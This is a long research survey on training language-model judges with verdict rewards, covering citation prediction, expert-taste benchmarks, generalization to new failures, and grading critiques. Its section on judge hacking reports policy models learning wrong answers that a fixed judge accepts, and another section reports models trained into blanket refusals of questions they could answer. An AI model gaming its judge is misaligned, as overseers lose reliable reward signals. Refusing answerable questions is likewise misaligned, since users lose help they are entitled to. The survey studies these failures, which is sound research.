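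### 720,341 pairs of papers

The researchers started with 2.1 million preprints published through 2024 and paired papers from the same subfield and a similar date. They did this because citation rates vary by field and older papers have had longer to collect citations. They kept a pair if the less-cited paper had at least eight fewer citations than the other and at least 30% fewer. That left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

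The judge reads both titles, abstracts and publication dates, reasons in writing, and predicts which paper has more citations. The reward is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise, and GRPO compares eight outputs per pair. One pass through the data produces about 5.8 million critiques, 26 times as many as J1's, so a rare but useful consideration has many more chances to appear. The KL penalty is also fairly weak, with β = 0.03. By the formula for the ideal policy, a consideration that makes verdicts right 80% of the time instead of 60% becomes about 790 times more likely relative to the others. A consideration that started in one critique in 1,000 would end up in 44% of them.

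Tong and colleagues ran their main test on 1,000 pairs of papers that were not in the training data and had larger citation gaps. Qwen3-30B, which Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions, rose from 69.7% to 82.7% after training. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% without this training, and the 1.1-point difference could easily be chance. The trained judge was behind GPT-5.4 on computer science papers (83.5% to 87.5%) but ahead on mathematics and physics.

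### How much of the gain is consistency

The judge sees every test pair in both orders and gets credit only if it picks the more-cited paper both times. As with J1's stricter reward, guessing independently each time scores 25% and always choosing the first paper scores 0%. But a consistent, irrelevant rule, such as preferring the longer title, scores about 50%. A judge whose verdicts are unrelated to citations should do no better than about 50%, because it will be wrong in both orders as often as it is right in both.

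The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, rose from 5.3% to 61.9%. It started far below what independent guessing would give, so on most pairs it must have either repeated the same letter in both orders or failed to give a readable answer. Formatting was probably part of the problem, because the same untrained model scored 10.1% on GPQA, a science test with four options per question, where guessing would give 25%. Becoming consistent and readable could have taken it to 50% without any knowledge of what gets cited, so only the last 12 points require something that correlates with citations.

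For the larger models, the results allow a wide range of changes in accuracy averaged over the two orders. As in the J4R calculation, this average is the strict score plus half the share of pairs that the judge gets right in exactly one order. It is highest when the judge gets every remaining pair right in one order. The table compares each model's highest possible average before training with its lowest possible average afterwards, which is its strict score.

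| Base model | Strict score before | Highest possible average before | Strict score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.3% | 52.7% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.0% | 64.0% | 72.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2% | 75.1% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58.2% | 79.1% | 79.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 63.5% | 81.8% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.1% | 79.1% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 69.7% | 84.9% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.3% | 73.2% | 57.9% |

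In the last four rows, greater consistency alone could account for the whole rise, but only in the extreme case where the untrained model was right in one order on every pair it didn't get right in both. A more moderate guess is that Qwen3-30B's verdict changed with the order on 20% of pairs before training and 5% afterwards. Its average accuracy would then have risen from 79.7% to 85.2%, a gain of 5.5 points instead of 13. Publishing the share of switched verdicts would show how much of the rise came from consistency.

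A test with different labels gives firmer evidence of a real improvement. Tong and colleagues also had the judges predict which of two submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, received higher review scores. Qwen2.5-14B rose from 42.6% to 85.4% on the strict measure. Its average accuracy before training can't have been above 71.3%, so that average rose by at least 14 points. Greater consistency can't explain all of this gain, though better formatting might explain some of it.

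### Transfer to new papers, fields and measures

The two Qwen3 judges, trained only on citations of papers from 2024 and earlier, improved on every other test too.

| Test | Pairs | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations of papers from 2025 | 904 | 64.7% → 80.9% | 71.7% → 83.1% |
| The subset from September to December 2025 | 194 | 68.6% → 80.4% | 69.6% → 81.4% |
| ICLR review scores | 611 | 65.3% → 79.4% | 76.8% → 88.5% |
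| Online attention (Altmetric score) | 599 | 70.5% → 82.6% | 78.1% → 86.3% |
| Citations of biology preprints | 160 | 53.1% → 56.3% | 65.0% → 70.6% |

Alibaba released both base models before the papers from the last four months of 2025 appeared, so the judges can't have memorized those papers' citation counts. The biology preprints come from a server and a field that weren't in the training data. The gains there are five pairs for the smaller judge and nine for the larger one, which could be chance.

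Two further tests limit the judge's use of simple shortcuts. In one, both papers are linked to the same computer science professor and come from the same subfield and quarter of the year, so the judge can't choose correctly just by recognising the work of a famous group. In the other, the two abstracts are close in topic, as measured by a separate language model. The Qwen3 judges gained between 8.3 and 11.8 points on these tests, so fame and broad topic can't account for the whole improvement.

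However, greater consistency would raise scores on all of these tests, because a judge that stops favouring the first paper improves on any set of pairs. Qwen3-30B's gains are also fairly uniform, at 13.0 points on the main test, 11.4 on papers from 2025 and 11.8 on review scores.

Tong and colleagues trained separate judges on computer science papers alone and tested them on other subjects. On physics, Qwen3-30B rose from 64.4% to 70.9% after training on computer science alone, and to 81.2% after training on all fields. The additional 10 points might reflect something specific to physics, but the full training set is also almost ten times as large. Qwen2.5-32B rose from 60.3% to 79.1% on physics after training on computer science alone, and to 79.4% after training on all fields. Nearly 600,000 pairs of physics papers added almost nothing to what it had gained from computer science, which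 suggests that it learned to apply some general standard, or to be consistent.

### Would a latent criterion produce the same results?

The transfer tests can distinguish a broad standard from a narrow shortcut, but they can't show whether the base model already had that standard. If Qwen3-30B had already learned what makes a paper influential and the rewards only taught it to rely on that knowledge, it should still have improved on new papers, other fields and review scores, as it did.

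Several results support this explanation. Four of the eight base models scored clearly above 50% before training, so they could already predict citations to some extent. A majority vote of three general-purpose models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored 84.4% without any citation training, though that figure isn't strictly comparable because each model saw only one order, chosen at random.

The untrained judge was also useful as a source of rewards. Tong and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, with and without citation training, to reward a 30-billion-parameter model for proposing follow-up research ideas. The same three general-purpose models then compared its new ideas with those it had proposed before. The new ideas won 81.5% of the time when the trained judge supplied the reward and 73.0% when the untrained judge did. Most of the improvement over an even split therefore did not require citation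 training. However, the evaluators were also language models answering a question about citations, so they may share the untrained judge's preferences.

Other evidence points towards new learning. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training data, whereas it would probably have levelled off early if the model only needed to fix its format or stop favouring one position. The model could also have learned new facts from the labels. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, and the training prompt gives the date as 10 December 2025. If the citation counts are about that recent, they reflect another year of shifting interests. The base model couldn't have known which topics would become popular in 2025, but rewards based on those citations could teach it to favour them. That would be an absent criterion in the sense used here, though a shallow one. Researchers could test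 for this by checking whether the gains are larger for topics that took off after the base model's release than for topics that were already popular.

The judge's written reasons don't establish whether reinforcement learning taught it new criteria. In one example, the judge compares a paper on a reinforcement learning algorithm with one on generating training instructions. It correctly picks the algorithm, arguing that optimisation methods stay useful while data pipelines change quickly, but many models without this training could have made the same argument.

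As with J1 and J4R, the most useful missing comparison is with the untrained model's majority vote. If Qwen3-30B judged each pair about 30 times in each order and its majority verdict was right 83% of the time, the training would have added little beyond reliability. A probe on the base model's activations would also help if it were trained on labels from some fields and tested on others. Otherwise, with 720,341 labels, the probe could learn from scratch what gets cited.

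### Citations are not merit

Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as its expected total citations, and treat predicting that impact as part of scientific taste. But researchers cite papers for many reasons besides quality. A dataset or survey may collect thousands of citations because it is convenient, while a difficult proof may collect ten. If a trial with invented data attracts many citations before anyone discovers the fraud, the judge is rewarded for picking it. The judge is given only titles and abstracts, so it couldn't have checked the data.

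The ICLR result is the best evidence that the judges learned something closer to quality, since reviewers assess the whole paper. But the test used easy pairs. It kept only the top and bottom tenth of submissions each year, after removing those on which reviewers disagreed most or were least confident, and the median gap was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. Qwen3-30B scored 76.8% even before training. The judges also got better at predicting Altmetric scores, which count mentions in news and social media and, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge, measure attention rather than quality. A preference for fashionable topics might help predict both Altmetric scores and reviewers' ratings.

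*TastyBench* (2025) tested whether untrained models could predict how quickly a paper would gain citations. The leading models of the time did badly, and its authors also came to suspect that citation rates are a flawed measure of research taste.

### Asking experts instead

One alternative is to use experts' opinions as labels. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final 92 pairs include only cases in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart.

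The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, and nearly all the others were within the range expected from guessing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers match the preferences 77% of the time, based on scores from people who hadn't discussed the proposals with the researcher who supplied the label. On the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

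The comparison with people is somewhat uneven because the researchers had discussed the proposals with a colleague and the models had not. Before those discussions, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time across the whole dataset. Baig and colleagues attribute some of the remaining disagreements to different expectations about how well a technique would work, and others to different weights on importance, novelty and tractability. Experts' labels therefore contain a good deal of personal opinion, and a judge trained on them could learn the preferences of a few people.

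Some of the models' errors came from ignoring an instruction. Many proposals answered the same research question, and the rubric told both people and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered it, but the models still did. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. The models seem to have been partly able to apply the rubric's criterion but to have used a more obvious one instead, and training on verdicts might well correct this.

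These models' scores show only that general-purpose training hasn't fully taught them this kind of judgment, not that reinforcement learning fails on it, since nobody had trained them on the TASTE labels. Difficulty also explains part of the contrast with citations. A single model wrote all the TASTE proposals, and several rounds of filtering removed the weak ones, whereas the citation pairs include papers that hardly anyone cited. The benchmark has only 92 pairs, too few to train on. When Baig and colleagues put examples of the researchers' preferences in the prompt, the models often used crude rules, such as checking which techniques a researcher tended to like. A reward based on so few people's verdicts would probably reinforce the same rules.

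Experimental results would make better labels than citations or opinions, because they depend on whether an idea works. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how much computing a model needs to match an expert's result when the model designs the experiments and a fixed coding agent carries them out. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much as the best expert, although the uncertainty is large (the 95% interval is 1.15 to 4.37 times the expert's efficiency). This tests a different skill from comparing written proposals, since the model can learn from each experiment before it designs the next. Each attempt may also use up to 40 hours on a high-end GPU, so even one attempt for each of Tong and colleagues' 720,341 pairs could take 29 million GPU hours, whereas their citation labels already existed.

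## Whether trained judges catch unfamiliar kinds of failure

A judge that has learned from verdict rewards to catch dangerous drug combinations could still miss a new example, such as two medicines that never appeared together in training. It could also miss the failure when a stronger model commits it, for example by recommending clarithromycin to the simvastatin patient in an answer that gives the right dose, asks about allergies and correctly warns about grapefruit juice. Or the judge could face a new kind of failure, such as a conclusion that depends on a retracted trial, when source quality had not decided the verdict on any training pair.

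Success in one of these situations is weak evidence about the others. Tong and colleagues' citation judges improved on new papers, fields and measures of success, but in every test they still had to pick the paper that would attract more approval or attention.

### Familiar mistakes in stronger models' answers

Singh and colleagues tested what happens to a trained judge when better models come out. They used olympiad-style mathematics problems (DeepScaleR) and multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects (MMLU-Pro), all with known answers. Nine models answered each question 20 times. On the mathematics problems, four weaker and mostly older models were right 17–26% of the time and five stronger ones 42–50%. The judge received pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect, with both answers in a pair from the same model, so it couldn't succeed by recognising which model was better.

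The researchers trained three judges, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, on pairs from either the weak or the strong models. They then tested them on new questions and counted a pair only if the verdict was right in both orders. If Acc_strong(J_weak) is the accuracy on strong models' answers of a judge trained on weak models' answers, their two main measures are

FutureProof = Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak)

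RefreshAdvantage = Acc_strong(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_weak)

On the mathematics problems, every judge trained on weak models' answers did worse on strong models' answers, whatever the training method (FutureProof was always negative). Retraining on strong models' answers always helped (RefreshAdvantage was always positive), by up to 7.6 points for the largest judge.

With one exception, judges trained on strong models' answers scored higher on those than on weak models' answers, so the strong models' mistakes weren't inherently harder to catch. Much of the loss behind a negative FutureProof must therefore have come from unfamiliarity with the strong models' answers rather than from subtler mistakes. The judges seem to have learned partly what mistakes look like in particular models' writing, since a general method of checking mathematics should have depended less on which model wrote the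 answer.

Nearly all the judges also did worse on new questions than on new answers to their training questions. A judge that has memorized the solution to a training question can pick the correct answer without checking the reasoning, so scores on training questions may overstate what it has learned about judging.

These results bear only indirectly on reinforcement learning. Singh and colleagues trained judges with supervised fine-tuning on a teacher model's critiques, with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a judge to favour good outputs over bad ones, and with a mixture of the two. They didn't test whether judges trained with reinforcement learning hold up better with stronger models. Such judges might, because reinforcement learning usually changes a model less than imitation does and so may teach it less that is specific to its training answers.

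### Which lessons apply beyond the training set

A judge can catch a new kind of failure only if something it learned from individual labels generalizes beyond them. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied which lessons generalize. They trained models to answer questions rather than judge answers, but based the rewards on a grader's verdicts.

In 814 runs, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters either answered short factual questions from memory or replied "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned 0.5, so answering had a higher expected reward only when the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer. Each run trained a model with GRPO on 750 questions and tested it on about 750 others. The graders included an answer key, five language-model judges of similar size to the trained models,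 the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, and a judge that saw the reference answer.

What models learned from a grader's verdicts on individual answers hardly carried over to new questions. One artificial grader accepted a fixed, arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After a model was trained with this grader, the grader accepted 83–85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35–36% of those to new questions, which is no better than chance. The model had memorised which wrong answers earned a reward.

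Correct verdicts carried over to new questions only slightly more. With the three best-informed graders, training corrected 1.5 to 2.0 answers per hundred new questions and made 1.1 to 1.5 correct answers wrong. Some of this change didn't depend on the grader's knowledge. When Yue and Vance rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own earlier answers, training corrected 0.8 answers per hundred and made 1.1 wrong. Compared with that, the better-informed graders added 0.4 to 1.2 correct answers per hundred. Training with them also didn't teach the models which answers to withhold. The untrained models did about as well by answering each question 32 times and abstaining on the questions where their answers disagreed most.

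Verdicts on a whole category of question had a much larger effect. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B could name the capitals of 187 former states absent from the training set, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. It also correctly answered 12 training questions about capitals of other former states. A judge, set to accept only the answers in which it had the most confidence, rejected 11 of those 12. After training, the model replied "I don't know" for 98% of the 187 capitals but still answered nearly all questions about present-day capitals.

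Yue and Vance tested whether those few verdicts were responsible by copying judges' verdicts on the training questions and changing only the 12 about former states. The table shows how often the trained model then refused to name a former state's capital that it had known.

| Model | Grader's strictness | None of the 12 rejected | Four rejected | All 12 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Accepts as many answers as the answer key | 5% | – | 90% |
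| Llama-3.1-8B | Accepts 35% of answers | 31% | 85% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Accepts 35% of answers | 15% | 41% | 76% |

When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the Llama models gave the right capital in 94% of the cases they had refused, so training had not erased the capitals. The models had also become stricter than the judges that trained them, refusing 62–95% of the former-state capitals that their own judge would have accepted. Neither overall accuracy nor the overall rate of abstention revealed the problem.

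Combining judges didn't help, because the judges raised similar objections. A majority vote of five judges still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers, and models trained on that vote refused 85% and 95% of requests in the category.

These results suggest that what a model learns in training carries over to new questions when the model can tell from the text alone where it applies. A model can easily recognise a question about a former state, but it can't tell from a question's wording whether a grader would have corrected the answer. It can just as easily recognise an answer's form, such as its length, and training with graders that favoured long answers made models write longer answers to new questions in all eight runs that tested this.

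A judge might therefore find it easier to learn to distrust advice to patients who take several medicines than to learn which new combinations are dangerous. It would then catch some unfamiliar interactions but also reject safe prescriptions. A few mistaken labels could similarly teach a judge to reject a whole class of sound answers. In the capitals experiment, the largest effect of training also required no new ability. The model could already recognise former states and say "I don't know", and the rewards taught it to give that answer when asked about them.

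The comparison with judges has limits. The trained models wrote only a few words, so they had no room to learn a procedure such as listing a patient's medicines and checking each pair. A judge that writes a critique has that room, and Yuan and colleagues' string experiments suggest that a procedure can apply to new cases even when individual facts don't. Yue and Vance also used a KL penalty that kept the models close to their starting point, which may have limited how much they learned. In a task about refusing requests, the judges' mistaken rejections weren't concentrated in categories, so Yue and Vance couldn't test whether the effect extends beyond factual questions.

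### When answers adapt to the judge

A judge that supplies rewards also changes the answers it has to grade, because training makes the answers it wrongly accepts more common.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models to solve school word problems. The reward was a judge's estimate of whether each solution was correct. The judge did not see the reference answer and stayed fixed during training. With a 3-billion-parameter judge and a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the judge's acceptance rate on 200 held-out problems rose from 57% to 91%. The model's average accuracy started at 33%, never rose above that, and ended at 25%. At least 66% of answers were therefore wrong but accepted by the end, compared with at least 24% at the start.

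The model may be part of the reason accuracy stayed flat. When Wang rewarded the same model for correct answers, it gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance. The comparison is clearer for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which gained 5.4 points when rewarded for correct answers but had no detectable gain when rewarded by the 3-billion-parameter judge. That judge's acceptance still rose from 0.69 to 0.90.

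Across 12 combinations of judge and model, judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers before training ended up accepting fewer additional wrong ones. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, acceptance of the smaller model's answers rose only from 0.47 to 0.58. Judges could still accept quite ordinary mistakes, such as a solution that worked out three numbers correctly but then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

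*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* reports that models can also learn outputs that mislead even reasoning judges. It also found that a judge's agreement with a stronger judge on a fixed test did not reliably indicate its value as a source of rewards. A trained judge's benchmark score can overstate how well it will do in that role, because the benchmark's answers were not selected for their ability to mislead it.

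### Failures that untrained judges miss

Whether training helps a judge catch a new kind of failure depends on how well the judge could catch it before training. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) measured how well 14 judges without special training caught failures. They took the records and reports of AI agents doing research, planted one failure in a copy of each, and had the judges score the original and the copy separately. A judge succeeded if it gave the original a strictly higher score.

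The best judge for each type of failure caught 45.7% of reasoning failures, 54.5% of tool-use failures and 47.5% of final-report failures. A tie counted as a miss, so a miss doesn't necessarily mean that the judge preferred the flawed copy. One judge scored 0% on reasoning, presumably because it nearly always gave both versions the same score.

Results varied widely by type of failure. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 caught 91% of structural failures in tool use but only 37% of groundedness failures, in which the agent's evidence doesn't support its work. The exact 91% figure is unreliable because it represents 10 of 11 cases, but the other leading models also caught a higher share of structural failures than of groundedness failures.

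Judges often did better when they saw a smaller part of the record. When GPT-5.4 scored individual steps instead of the whole record, its success at catching reasoning failures rose from 37.1% to 55.7%. It evidently had the criterion needed to catch those additional failures but didn't apply it in a long record. Other failures, such as drifting off topic, were easier to catch in the whole record. A trained judge that catches more failures may therefore have learned where to look without learning any new criteria.

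The newest judges in the study date from the first half of 2026, and later models may miss fewer failures. Any test of a trained judge therefore needs fresh results from its base model, not a list of failures that earlier judges missed.

### Tests on new risks and new rules

The closest tests of whether judges catch new kinds of failure come from experiments on safety judges, which decide whether a request or response is harmful or breaks a rule. *RSafe* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter judge with GRPO on about 10,000 examples labelled safe or unsafe. It rewarded only a correct verdict and the required format, and it skipped supervised fine-tuning, so any improvement came from reinforcement learning. The prompt listed 18 categories of harm.

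Zheng and colleagues then tested the judge on WildGuardTest, which uses a different list of harms and was not part of the training data. The judge's F1 score rose from 0.772 with its usual instructions to 0.823 when the prompt contained WildGuardTest's own categories. F1 combines the share of the judge's warnings that are right with the share of harmful cases it catches, and a perfect score is 1. The researchers didn't run the untrained judge on this test, so how much training contributed is unknown. The two lists of harms probably overlap, since the researchers drew theirs from widely used benchmarks.

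The untrained judge was also scored on two other tests that are not listed among the training data. Training raised F1 from 0.758 to 0.764 on one and from 0.374 to 0.816 on the other, XSTest. But XSTest contains many harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and the training data included a similar collection. The judge may therefore have improved on XSTest by learning to raise fewer false alarms rather than by learning to catch a new kind of harm.

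*ProGuard* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach a judge to notice harms that aren't listed in its prompt. During training, the researchers randomly delete categories from the prompt. If an example belongs to a deleted category, the judge has to recognise that the harm isn't listed and suggest a name for it. But a category deleted from one prompt can appear in many others, so the judge may already be familiar with it.

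*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) trained one classifier on all 14 risk topics in a dataset and another with four of those topics removed. On three of the four missing topics, the second classifier did about as well as the first. However, the training was supervised rather than reinforcement learning, and the comparison does not show how well the model could recognise those topics before any safety training.

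*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) provides the most informative comparison with an untrained model. Its judge reads a set of rules and a conversation, then decides whether a chatbot broke any of the rules. The rules are often specific to a business, such as accepting returns only within 60 days, and no rule appears in both the training and test sets. The table shows F1 for the same 4-billion-parameter model before and after different kinds of training.

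| Training | Safety test (WildGuard) | New rules (DynaBench) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 26.7% |
| Safety examples: supervised, then GRPO | 79.6% | 33.3% |
| Business rules: supervised on verdicts only | 53.2% | 75.9% |
| Business rules: supervised on reasoning and verdicts, then GRPO | 68.0% | 75.4% |

Training on safety examples barely helped the judge apply the new rules, even though it could read them in its prompt. Training on varied business rules helped with both the new rules and safety, although the data covered no traditional safety categories. The variety of the training data seems to have mattered more than its similarity to the test. *UniGuard* (2026) reports a weaker effect for a smaller model. Adding written policies to that model's training raised its score from 64.78 to 70.26 on a test from the same domain, but only slightly on two other tests, including DynaBench.

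We can't credit reinforcement learning with the gains on new rules, because supervised training on verdicts alone did just as well. The extra 15 points on the safety test came from adding both written reasoning and GRPO, which Hoover and colleagues didn't test separately. They also designed the task so that it could be split into checks of single rules. To label the training conversations, they had GPT-4o check one rule at a time, because language models do that well, but the trained judge had to check all the rules at once.

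F1 can also rise because a judge flags more cases, even if its judgment is no better. On a test where half the cases are violations, a judge that flags every case has an F1 of 66.7%. The untrained 8-billion-parameter version of the same model scored 60.7% on the new rules, so the smaller model's 26.7% may be low partly because it flagged few cases.

Hoover and colleagues always gave the judge the written rule, so their results can't show whether it would have noticed the problem on its own. With a similar aim, *RewardAnything* (2025) uses GRPO to train a judge to rank answers by a written principle, so that it can apply new principles it is given.

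### A test that would decide the matter

A better experiment would use verdict rewards alone to train a judge on some categories of failure, then test it on another. For example, the training pairs could involve wrong doses, misread laboratory results and missing warnings, while the test pairs involve conclusions that rely on a retracted trial. Researchers would have to remove any training pair in which a retracted source affected the label.

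They would then run the untrained and trained judges on the same test, once with ordinary instructions and once with a written definition of the new category. Zheng and colleagues ran only the trained judge on their new test, with and without the definition. Hoover and colleagues ran both judges, but always with the definition. Neither experiment can show whether training helped more than adding the definition to the prompt would have.

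As in the herbal-extract example, each flawed answer should be paired with a sound one, and some of the sound answers should mention a retraction but base their conclusions on other evidence.

The invented scores below show how the results could distinguish between several explanations. They use Ghafouri's paired measure, where 0 means the judge can't tell flawed answers from sound ones.

| What training did | Untrained, no definition | Untrained, definition | Trained, no definition | Trained, definition |
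|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made the judge use a latent criterion | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Taught only the training categories | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Taught the judge to apply written definitions | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Taught the judge to carry out the new check unprompted | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Made the judge overlook other categories | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

If a definition of an unfamiliar failure helps the untrained judge as much as training does, the judge already had the criterion and only needed prompting to apply it. If the untrained judge can't use the definition but the trained judge catches the failure without it, training has probably taught the judge to combine checks in a way that applies beyond the training categories. Testing each of those checks separately on the untrained judge would help confirm this, since the untrained judge could also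 have failed because the definition was badly worded.

Comparing the trained judge with the untrained judge's majority vote would show how much of the gain comes merely from greater consistency. Training another judge on the held-out category as well would show how high the score could go. Researchers should also repeat the experiment with different categories left out, because a retracted trial may resemble one of the training categories more than it seems to.

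Testing a judge on a held-out category of failure can't show that it learned a new criterion if that criterion depends on a fact it lacks. For example, a judge trained to catch wrong doses won't learn from that training that a new antibiotic blocks the enzyme CYP3A4. Success on the held-out category would show that the judge can combine or apply knowledge it already has in a situation its training didn't cover.

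Existing collections of planted failures could supply some of the test pairs, but many of their categories are too small to give a precise score. Suppose a judge flags only the flawed answer in 50% of pairs and only the sound one in 10%, so that its score is the difference, 0.40. With 400 pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 0.07. *Time to REFLECT* has only 11 structural tool failures, and with 11 pairs the margin is about 0.39.

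## Ways to supply a criterion that verdict rewards cannot teach

A verdict label shows which answer is better but not why. If a judge never notices that a conclusion relies on a retracted trial, developers may have to supply information the label leaves out, such as a grade for the critique, a program's output, or a document the judge hasn't read.

### Grading the critique

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a judge for mathematical proofs at the Chinese company DeepSeek. The judge lists the flaws it finds in a proof. It then gives a score of 1 if the proof is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal error. Mathematical experts had scored the training proofs on the same scale. For any output in the required format, the reward was

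R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

where s is the experts' score and s′ is the judge's. A judge that correctly gave a flawed proof 0 earned the full reward even if it had invented the flaws it listed.

To fix this, the team first trained a judge on the scores alone. Experts then read its critiques and graded each one 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score. The team used these grades to train a second model, here called the checker, which reads the problem, the proof and the critique and predicts the experts' grade. They then trained the judge with the checker's grade as an extra factor in the reward:

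R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

R_format is 1 if the output has the required format and 0 otherwise, and R_meta is the checker's grade. Because the factors multiply, a correct score based on an invented flaw gets zero reward if the checker grades the critique 0.

On validation proofs, the average grade of the judge's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. The same checker assigned these grades and supplied the training reward, so part of the rise may come from critiques that suit the checker rather than from better mathematics. The unchanged accuracy suggests that the judge learned to give better reasons for its scores, not to catch flawed proofs it used to pass. People supplied the standard by writing the rubric, scoring the proofs and grading the critiques.

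The checker could also predict the right grade for a bad reason, since it too learned from a reward for matching labels. Shao and colleagues argue that confirming a reported flaw, as the checker does, takes less skill than finding one. In the last two rounds of training, they relied on this difference to replace human labels entirely. The judge wrote many critiques of each new proof, and the checker assessed the reported flaws several times. The proof got the lowest score that enough confirmed critiques supported.

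Even an imperfect checker can greatly reduce the guessing problem. In the earlier example of a judge that mostly guesses, only 0.19% of the rewarded critiques contained the useful step. If all the other critiques give invalid reasons and a checker rejects 90% of them, that share rises to 1.9%. If it rejects 99%, the share rises to 16%. But if no critique ever contains the step, there is nothing to reward.

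### Does a better critique lead to a better verdict?

In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of reward directly. They collected 888 model-written proofs for university and doctoral-exam problems. Experts analysed each proof in full, separating fatal errors from those that a small correction would fix. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but its explanation agreed well enough with the experts' analysis for only 55.1% of all invalid proofs. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore had a wrong or incomplete reason.

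The researchers then trained a 35-billion-parameter judge with GRPO. They rewarded one version only for its verdicts, and another for how well its whole output, including the critique, matched the experts' analysis of the same proof. Another language model graded the match. This is much easier than the task of DeepSeek's checker because the grader has the experts' analysis, and its grades matched human assessments 96.7% of the time. The table shows results on 94 held-out proofs. Each row from the third down adds one change to those above it, and balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the two rates.

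| Training | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Reward for the critique as well | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| More expert-labelled difficult proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| Repaired proofs as valid examples | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| Accept only if all eight passes accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |

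The verdict reward made the judge stricter, so it rejected more invalid proofs but also more valid ones. Rewarding the critique added 2.6 points to balanced F1, which could easily be chance with 94 proofs. Most of the improvement came from rebalancing the training data. The difficult proofs that experts had labelled were mostly invalid, which taught the judge to reject too much. The researchers had models repair some of the invalid proofs using the experts' suggestions, then added about 1,200 of the repaired proofs as valid examples. The held-out proofs were new to the judge, but it may have trained on other proofs of the same problems.

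In the last row, the judge reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. Acceptance of valid proofs fell by only 2 points from 81.4%, and 15% of invalid proofs still passed all eight times. If the passes were independent, the judge would accept only about 19% of valid proofs (0.814⁸) and almost no invalid ones. The judge evidently tends to miss the same flaws on every pass. Repeated checks can therefore strengthen a criterion that the judge applies some of the time, but they do little for one it never applies.

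### Learning from a better-informed copy

A judge may find a mistake much more easily when it can see a correct solution. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) uses this to train a judge without human grades. The judge writes a critique of a solution without seeing the reference answer. A copy of the model that does see the reference then predicts each next token of that critique. Training moves the judge's probabilities towards the copy's, and a smaller part of the objective rewards correct verdicts. Where the copy would have pointed out an invalid step, the judge becomes more likely to do so, even if it has never written such an objection itself. GRPO can't do this, because it only reinforces critiques the judge has sampled.

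Wu and Raghunathan measured how much the critiques helped another model fix its solutions. Qwen3-8B attempted hard problems and revised its answers for up to 20 rounds, using feedback from a judge of the same size. On mathematics problems it had solved in fewer than 20% of attempts, its final accuracy was 27.4% with the trained judge and 20.6% with an untrained one. On science problems it had never solved, the figures were 21.0% and 2.1%. Training a judge on verdicts alone helped only marginally.

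Part of the gain came from the critiques themselves. When the researchers replaced the judge's verdicts with the correct ones, the untrained judge's critiques raised accuracy by 5.2 points compared with a bare statement that the solution seemed wrong. The trained judge's critiques added another 3.2 points.

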